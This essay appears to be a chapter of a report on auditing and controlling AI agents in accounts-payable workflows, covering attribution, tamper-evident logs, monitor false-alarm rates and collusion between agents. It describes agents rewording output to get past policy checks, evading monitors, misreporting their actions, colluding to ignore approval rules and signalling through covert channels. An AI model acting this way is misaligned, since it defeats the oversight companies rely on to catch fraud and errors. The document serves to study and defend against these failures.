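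Giving agents their own identities solves much of this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both the person who authorised the work and the specific agent doing it. Microsoft is extending its agent identities so that customers can tell a person's actions from those an agent takes for that person. The log entry for a payment would then name the accounts-payable agent and the finance employee who authorised the task.

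Longer chains of agents are harder to trace because they can lose the link to the task that a human authorised. Surapani and colleagues call this the "attribution gap". To close it, a company has to match events across agents that log in different formats, attach the original task and its limits to every request, and keep all the intermediate logs until an investigation ends. One agent that summarises instead of passing on the details can break the trail. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, gives the example of a workflow that reduces its workers' output to "the agent decided X". The log may be complete in form, but a reader can no longer tell who acted for whom.

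A digital signature can't show whether a clerk acted or an agent used her key. NIST asks for irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed an action, and suggests digital signatures among other means. But a valid signature shows only that someone used the key, so the agent's signature would look exactly like the clerk's.

### True entries and missing fields

Even a complete, unaltered and correctly attributed log may lack a fact the auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and then sends an approved email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the first version of the email and the agent got approval on its second attempt, after rewording it. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the agent corrected an honest mistake or found wording that would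 get past the check.

They argue that a defensible audit needs to establish five things: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also prove a result about compliance. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, and recording more events of the same kind doesn't help. For example, a rule might forbid payments to a bank account that nobody has confirmed by telephone. If the log has no field for confirmations, it won't show whether the agent followed the rule.

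Such omissions can be deliberate. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* notes that Microsoft designed the main Microsoft 365 audit log to record only metadata about a Copilot conversation, not the prompt itself, so investigators have to get the text from a different tool. There are good privacy reasons for this, but a company should know before an incident which questions it can't answer from its log.

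Adding fields to an audit log helps only when someone other than the agent fills them in. If the agent enters "purpose: equipment maintenance", the field is an accurate record of what the agent entered, but it is no evidence that anyone repaired a machine.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Even if a log records every useful field, it is too long for people to read. Microsoft reports that it already operates hundreds of thousands of agents. If each took ten actions a day, they would produce more than a million events daily, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones.

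Imagine a company with a million events a day, one of which is harmful. Its monitor catches a harmful event 90% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one only 0.1% of the time, which sounds excellent. The monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and the chance that any given alert is real is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.001 \times 999{,}999} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}112}$$

About 1 alert in 1,100 is real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take over 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. Those people would close false alarms for most of a day before they reached a real alert, and they would probably start closing alerts faster.

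The 90% detection rate is also optimistic for an evasive agent, since it applies to harmful events that look somewhat unusual. If the agent knows roughly what the monitor flags and cuts its chance of detection to 5%, only about 1 alert in 20,000 would be real.

Checking fewer events may help more than making the monitor more accurate. Suppose that only 2,000 of the million events release a payment or change bank details, and that the harmful event is among them. If the same monitor checked only those 2,000, it would raise about two false alarms a day, and nearly a third of its alerts would be real. One person could investigate every alert properly, including calling the supplier. The company would then miss harm in the other events, such as the theft of payroll data, so it first has to decide which actions it must not miss.

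Even an accurate alert may not reveal whether an attacker is involved. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ warns that an attacker working through an agent may behave much like a company's own agent trying to get past its limits. He advises looking at what happened before and after the attempt, which again is possible only if the log recorded those events.

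### Recorders outside the agent

Several proposals take the job of recording away from the agent. The most detailed is a system that Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and tested. It intercepts each tool call and stores eight kinds of information:

- the action that the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval, including the text that the approver saw
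- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had consulted
- the versions of the software involved
- the agent or person who delegated the task

The text shown to the approver is particularly worth keeping. If the accounts-payable agent used a false story about an emergency repair to get a payment approved, the investigator can read the story and check it.

The recorder links entries in a hash chain, groups them into hash trees, and periodically publishes a 32-byte summary on a public blockchain, which no single company can rewrite. In tests on simulated workloads, it detected every edited, deleted, reordered or forked record, with no false positives. It added about 48 microseconds per event. Publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, or $23 a day for a company that logs a million events daily. Most companies wouldn't need the blockchain, since Bindschaedler and colleagues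 say that hash chains and write-once storage are enough for internal audits. Publishing becomes worthwhile when two organisations dispute what an agent did and have no third party they both trust.

The structured fields also made investigation easier. When the researchers searched for policy-check events, every result from a query on the fields was relevant, compared with about 13 in every 1,000 from a plain text search.

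Delay is a weak reason for not having such a recorder. Nian and colleagues tested a system that both checks actions in advance and keeps tamper-evident records, and measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which nobody would notice in a payment run. Yet only two of the approaches they surveyed protected their records against tampering.

The limits resemble those of the older schemes. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't promise completeness, so the log won't include an action that never passes through the recorder. If the agent takes over the machine running the recorder, new entries can't be trusted, and recent ones are at risk until the recorder publishes its next summary or copies them elsewhere. A company would do better to put the recorder at the payment system than beside the agent, because every payment has to go through that system and the agent doesn't run on it.

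### The agent's own account

A recorder can show that the agent paid the false contractor but not why. In 2026, the reports that developers publish about new models, called system cards, have described occasional cases of models concealing or misreporting what they did. An agent's explanation of its own conduct is therefore a claim for investigators to check.

Experts disagree about whether to log the agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log it, including plans the agent rejected and how the documents it read influenced it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out, arguing that its form varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that some providers may forbid customers to log it.

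The deeper doubt is whether the reasoning is *faithful*, that is, whether it reflects the process that produced the action. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes this from *monitorability*, which is whether an outside monitor can use the reasoning to oversee the model. Reasoning can have either quality without the other. An agent might invent its reasons for choosing a supplier but mention in passing that the supplier has no address, which would still help a monitor. Or it might reason faithfully in shorthand that no reviewer understands. Agents also add further steps, from reasoning to action and from action to monitoring, and each has its own weaknesses.

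An agent's written reasoning is much better evidence of wrongdoing than of innocence. If the accounts-payable agent writes that it will split a payment to hide it from the second agent, the company should freeze the first agent's account at once. But the company learns very little when the agent writes only that the invoices look correct, especially if it expects somebody to read its reasoning.

Swapping the suppliers' names on simulated invoices can reveal favouritism and test the agent's explanation of how it orders payments. If the agent says it pays the oldest invoice first but the order of payment follows the names, the stated reason was false or incomplete. The company should also compare the stated rule with real payments, in case the agent recognises the test and changes its behaviour.

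Future agents may also write down less of their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites research on training models to reason in a "continuous latent space", that is, in internal numerical states instead of words. It also cites a September 2026 Fortune article about safety experts who worried that a new architecture, reportedly used in OpenAI's Astra, would make models harder to control. Companies that rely on written reasoning should ask the provider whether an update changes how much of it they can see. Such a change wouldn't affect a payment system's record of what the agent requested, because that record doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

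## Collusion between agents and the separation of duties

In the accounts-payable case, the $10,000 rule protects the company only if the second agent refuses payments that the first agent shouldn't make. The rule is an example of *separation of duties*, which splits a sensitive action so that no single principal can complete it. Businesses did this long before computers. One employee orders the goods, another records the delivery and a third releases the money, so a thief needs a colleague who is dishonest or careless.

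David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duties central to their 1987 account of commercial computer security. They argued that most businesses have more to lose from false records than from leaked ones. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security*, summarizing their argument, explains that ledgers and stock lists describe things people can count, so a company can check its records against its money and stock. Separation of duties keeps that check reliable, because someone who both pays for 40 crates and counts them can hide the fact that only 39 arrived.

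Separation of duties assumes that the parties fail independently, so that one party's mistake or dishonesty doesn't make the other's more likely. Among people this is often roughly true. A clerk who proposes a fraud can't be sure how her colleague will react, and she may lose her job for asking. The assumption is less likely to hold for two agents that run on the same model and read the same vendor records.

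### How often people collude

Even among people, the assumption fails fairly often. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) publishes what it believes is the largest study of fraud by employees against their employers. Its latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), gives these figures:

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
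| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

The figures come from an online survey of certified fraud examiners conducted between July and September 2025. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable.

Because the survey asks for the largest case, it probably overstates both the typical loss and the share of frauds that involve collusion. It also can't count thefts that never happened because a would-be thief found no accomplice, so it doesn't measure how well separation of duties works overall.

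ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get past controls together. That is plausible, but causation may also run the other way, since a large theft may need more people. Not every accomplice defeats separation of duties. For example, a vendor can send false invoices but doesn't approve them. When examiners said who else took part, other employees made up 48% of the answers and vendors made up 29%.

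### Two agents and one mistake

Suppose that each of the two agents makes the wrong decision on 1% of large invoices. If $p$ is that error rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$P(\text{both err}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the agents always err together. With $\rho = 0$, both err on one invoice in 10,000. With $\rho = 0.5$, the probability is

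$$0.0001 + 0.5 \times 0.0099 = 0.00505$$

or about one in 200. On 20,000 large invoices, the company would make about 101 bad payments instead of two.

Once the first agent has made a mistake, the chance that the second agent misses it is $p + \rho(1-p)$, which is 50.5%. An approver that is right 99% of the time therefore catches only about half of the first agent's mistakes.

The formula describes accidental errors, but an evasive agent would choose which bad invoices to submit. If the approver runs on the same model, the agent may be able to predict which invoices the approver will accept. The approver could then miss far more than half of the bad ones.

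Both agents can fail on the same invoice for any of three reasons. They may share a flaw, such as misreading a foreign date format, without exchanging any messages. One may persuade the other, as with the false story about an emergency repair. Or they may coordinate deliberately, acting on an understanding that the company wouldn't accept. Cutting off messages between the agents would stop the persuasion, but both would still misread the dates.

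### How alike models' mistakes are

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which found that separately written programs do not fail independently, contrary to what engineers had hoped. It also cites Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone. Language models learn from much of the same text, which is another reason for their failures to coincide.

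*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge also tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. An agent that approves invoices could likewise accept an error that it would have made itself.

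The most useful figures for the formula come from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which tested 15 current models from nine providers on 480 easier questions and 200 harder ones. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on the easier set and 0.38 on the harder one, not far below the 0.5 in the example. Using models from different providers barely reduced the correlation.

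Two copies of one model are much more alike. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. The table shows what these results would mean for two agents that each err 1% of the time:

| The second agent | Correlation | Both err on about |
|---|---|---|
| Fails independently | 0 | 1 invoice in 10,000 |
| Runs on another provider's model | 0.38–0.46 | 1 in 260 to 1 in 215 |
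| Runs on another model from the same provider | 0.40–0.53 | 1 in 245 to 1 in 190 |
| Runs on the same model | 0.95 | 1 in 106 |

These conversions are rough, because the tests involved other tasks and correlations may differ where errors are rarer. A few questions with faulty answer keys would also make good models appear to get the same questions wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a similar correlation of 0.43 between models from different laboratories, but it used only 41 questions and warns against relying on the size of the effect.

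Some evidence suggests that well-chosen reviewers can differ more than exam results imply. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models check whether other agents' work met a list of requirements, which is closer to an approver's job than an exam is. The models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for instance, was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory. How close this is to independence depends on how often the models erred, because frequent errors overlap more by chance.

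Adding a third or fourth approver is less useful than it sounds. Chen proves that the correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails together. In a larger test, all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%), about two and a half times what a standard statistical model based on the pairs predicted.

### Agents that talk to each other

Agents can make the same mistakes without any bad intent. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also coordinate against the people they work for. The researchers ran groups of agents on cooperative tasks, such as dividing up software jobs. They gave two agents in each group a private channel, which they described neutrally, without suggesting collusion. They compared each run with an otherwise identical one that had no private channel.

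Across 19 models, the private channel made the agents' conversations look more collusive to a model acting as judge, which scored them about half a point higher on a five-point scale. But the pair did not reliably gain at the other agents' expense. The average gain was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. Eleven of the 19 models showed some gain, but chance alone would produce about that many. A longer test of one model found a significant effect, though Nakamura and colleagues had picked that model because it scored high in the first test.

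When the researchers told the pair to pursue its own interest, 15 of the 19 models gained. Pairs did better if one member controlled a shared resource, such as the agent that distributed supplies among hospitals. An approving agent has that kind of position. So current models seem able to collude when something gives them a reason, but a private channel is not much of a reason by itself. (The roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack had a shared obstacle as well as a message board.)

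A badly designed approval rule can give agents a reason to collude. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's coding work. The rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete record of every tool call. These records were at least 2,000 characters long, but messages could hold only 200, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. The agents earned points for correctly judging whether the work was good, and it usually was, so accepting it without the record earned more points than following the rule.

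Cahyono waited until a pair had twice accepted each other's work in breach of the rule, saved the agents' memories, and restarted them under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then broke the rule, for 15 pairs of each model:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
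| Unexplained penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty and a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent only partly stopped the collusion. Without a reward, the new agent always refused to collude, but the old one kept accepting unverified work. While the reward continued, the pair usually started colluding again, even when the new agent was a different model (69 of 90 runs within five rounds).

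Removing the message limit worked best. The agents could then exchange complete records, and when Cahyono planted faulty work, two models rejected all of it and the third missed two of 45 cases.

This was a small study, and most of what it calls collusion was two agents ignoring a rule they couldn't obey. No agent stole anything, but the same habit would matter in accounts payable. If a company requires the approving agent to see a signed delivery note, but the system can't display delivery notes and managers reward quick approvals, both agents may learn that the note doesn't matter. The company would then have lost that safeguard before any agent became evasive.

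### Signalling without messages

If talking helps agents collude, the company could forbid the two agents to communicate. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) shows why this ban is harder to enforce than it sounds. Lampson used the term *confinement problem* for the situation of a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to keep it from reporting back to the program's owner.

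Blocking a program's messages and file access isn't enough to stop it from leaking information. The program has to send its owner a bill, and the amount can carry information. The program also affects how busy the computer is, which another program on the same computer can detect. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the effect on load a *covert channel*, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

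Total isolation would solve the problem, but he described it as "quite impractical" because a useful program has to call on other programs. He thought the operating system could control what a program puts into these channels, though this might take substantial resources. The less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit how much information can get through. Slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably.

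Besides sharing a computer, two payment agents work on the same invoices in the same payment system, and the first agent has to send its request to the second for approval. The company can't remove that connection without removing the approval.

Limiting the amount of information also helps less here than it did in Lampson's case. A few bits are of little use to an owner who wants a customer's files, but one bit is enough to tell an approving agent that has already agreed to help whether to approve a particular invoice. Isolation is therefore much better at preventing one agent from persuading another, which takes more than a few bits, than at stopping two agents that have already agreed to collude.

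Agents may be able to coordinate without exchanging even one bit. Cahyono cites earlier work in which models that couldn't communicate were more likely to settle on the same choice if they came from the same family. None of the experiments described here shows business agents secretly signalling to each other to steal money, and shared mistakes are probably the more common problem. But a company shouldn't treat two agents as independent just because it has blocked messages between them.

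### Making the second check more independent

Separating duties between agents starts with giving each one its own credentials and infrastructure, because an agent that can use the other's account can approve its own payments. Running the agents on different servers, under different administrators, also prevents one stolen password or faulty update from compromising both. The duplicate hosting and staff time add costs that a small firm may find hard to justify.

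The agents can remain dependent if they share data. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes two checks on a satellite catalogue that both imported the same table of status codes, so comparing their results could not reveal an error in the table. Someone found the errors by consulting the catalogue's own definitions. An approving agent has the same problem if it looks up the bank account in a vendor record that the first agent edited, even if the two agents run on separate servers. It should get the account number from the supplier's contract.

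Limits on messages, such as withholding the first agent's explanation, make persuasion harder but delay some legitimate payments. Nakamura and colleagues found that two related measures significantly reduced collusion: auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records. But a limit that also blocks necessary evidence can cause problems, as the 200-character limit did.

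A company can also clear the approving agent's memory after each invoice, which it can't do with a human clerk. Lampson required confined programs to keep no memory between calls, and clearing memory ended collusion in every pair of agents that Cahyono tested. But an approver with no memory can't notice that the same contractor has sent an identical invoice every month for a year. Separate software would have to look for such patterns.

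Using different models reduces shared mistakes, but by less than one might expect. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, switching one agent to another model made joint failures less likely in all six comparisons. Switching to a different vendor as well brought no clear further benefit. The substitute model was also weaker, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a weaker one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes earlier research in which combining models achieved less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently.

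The company has to pay for and test a second model, and it may have to accept a less capable approver. It should also measure how often both agents err on the same invoice, and repeat the measurement whenever either provider updates its model, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. The test needn't take long. If each agent errs on 1% of 1,000 test invoices, the expected number of shared errors is about 0.1 if the agents' errors are independent and about five if they have a correlation of 0.5. The same test would be worth running on Guardian Agents if they use the same model as the agents they supervise. However, it measures only accidental errors.

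How the company uses the second opinion also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A majority vote discards a correct answer when too few models give it. If the company instead holds a payment whenever the models disagree, it can use the dissent, but somebody then has to look into every disagreement, including those where the dissenting model was wrong.

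**Human approvers** probably make errors that are less alike than those of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models were older, and these figures don't measure how closely a person's errors match a model's, which is what matters when a clerk reviews an agent's work.

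Approving invoices takes the clerk's time, and if she saves time by relying on the agent's summary, she will repeat its mistakes. She can also be dishonest. Choosing the approver at random from several employees makes it harder for any of them to promise an accomplice that a particular invoice will go through, but a company with only one accounts clerk doesn't have that option.
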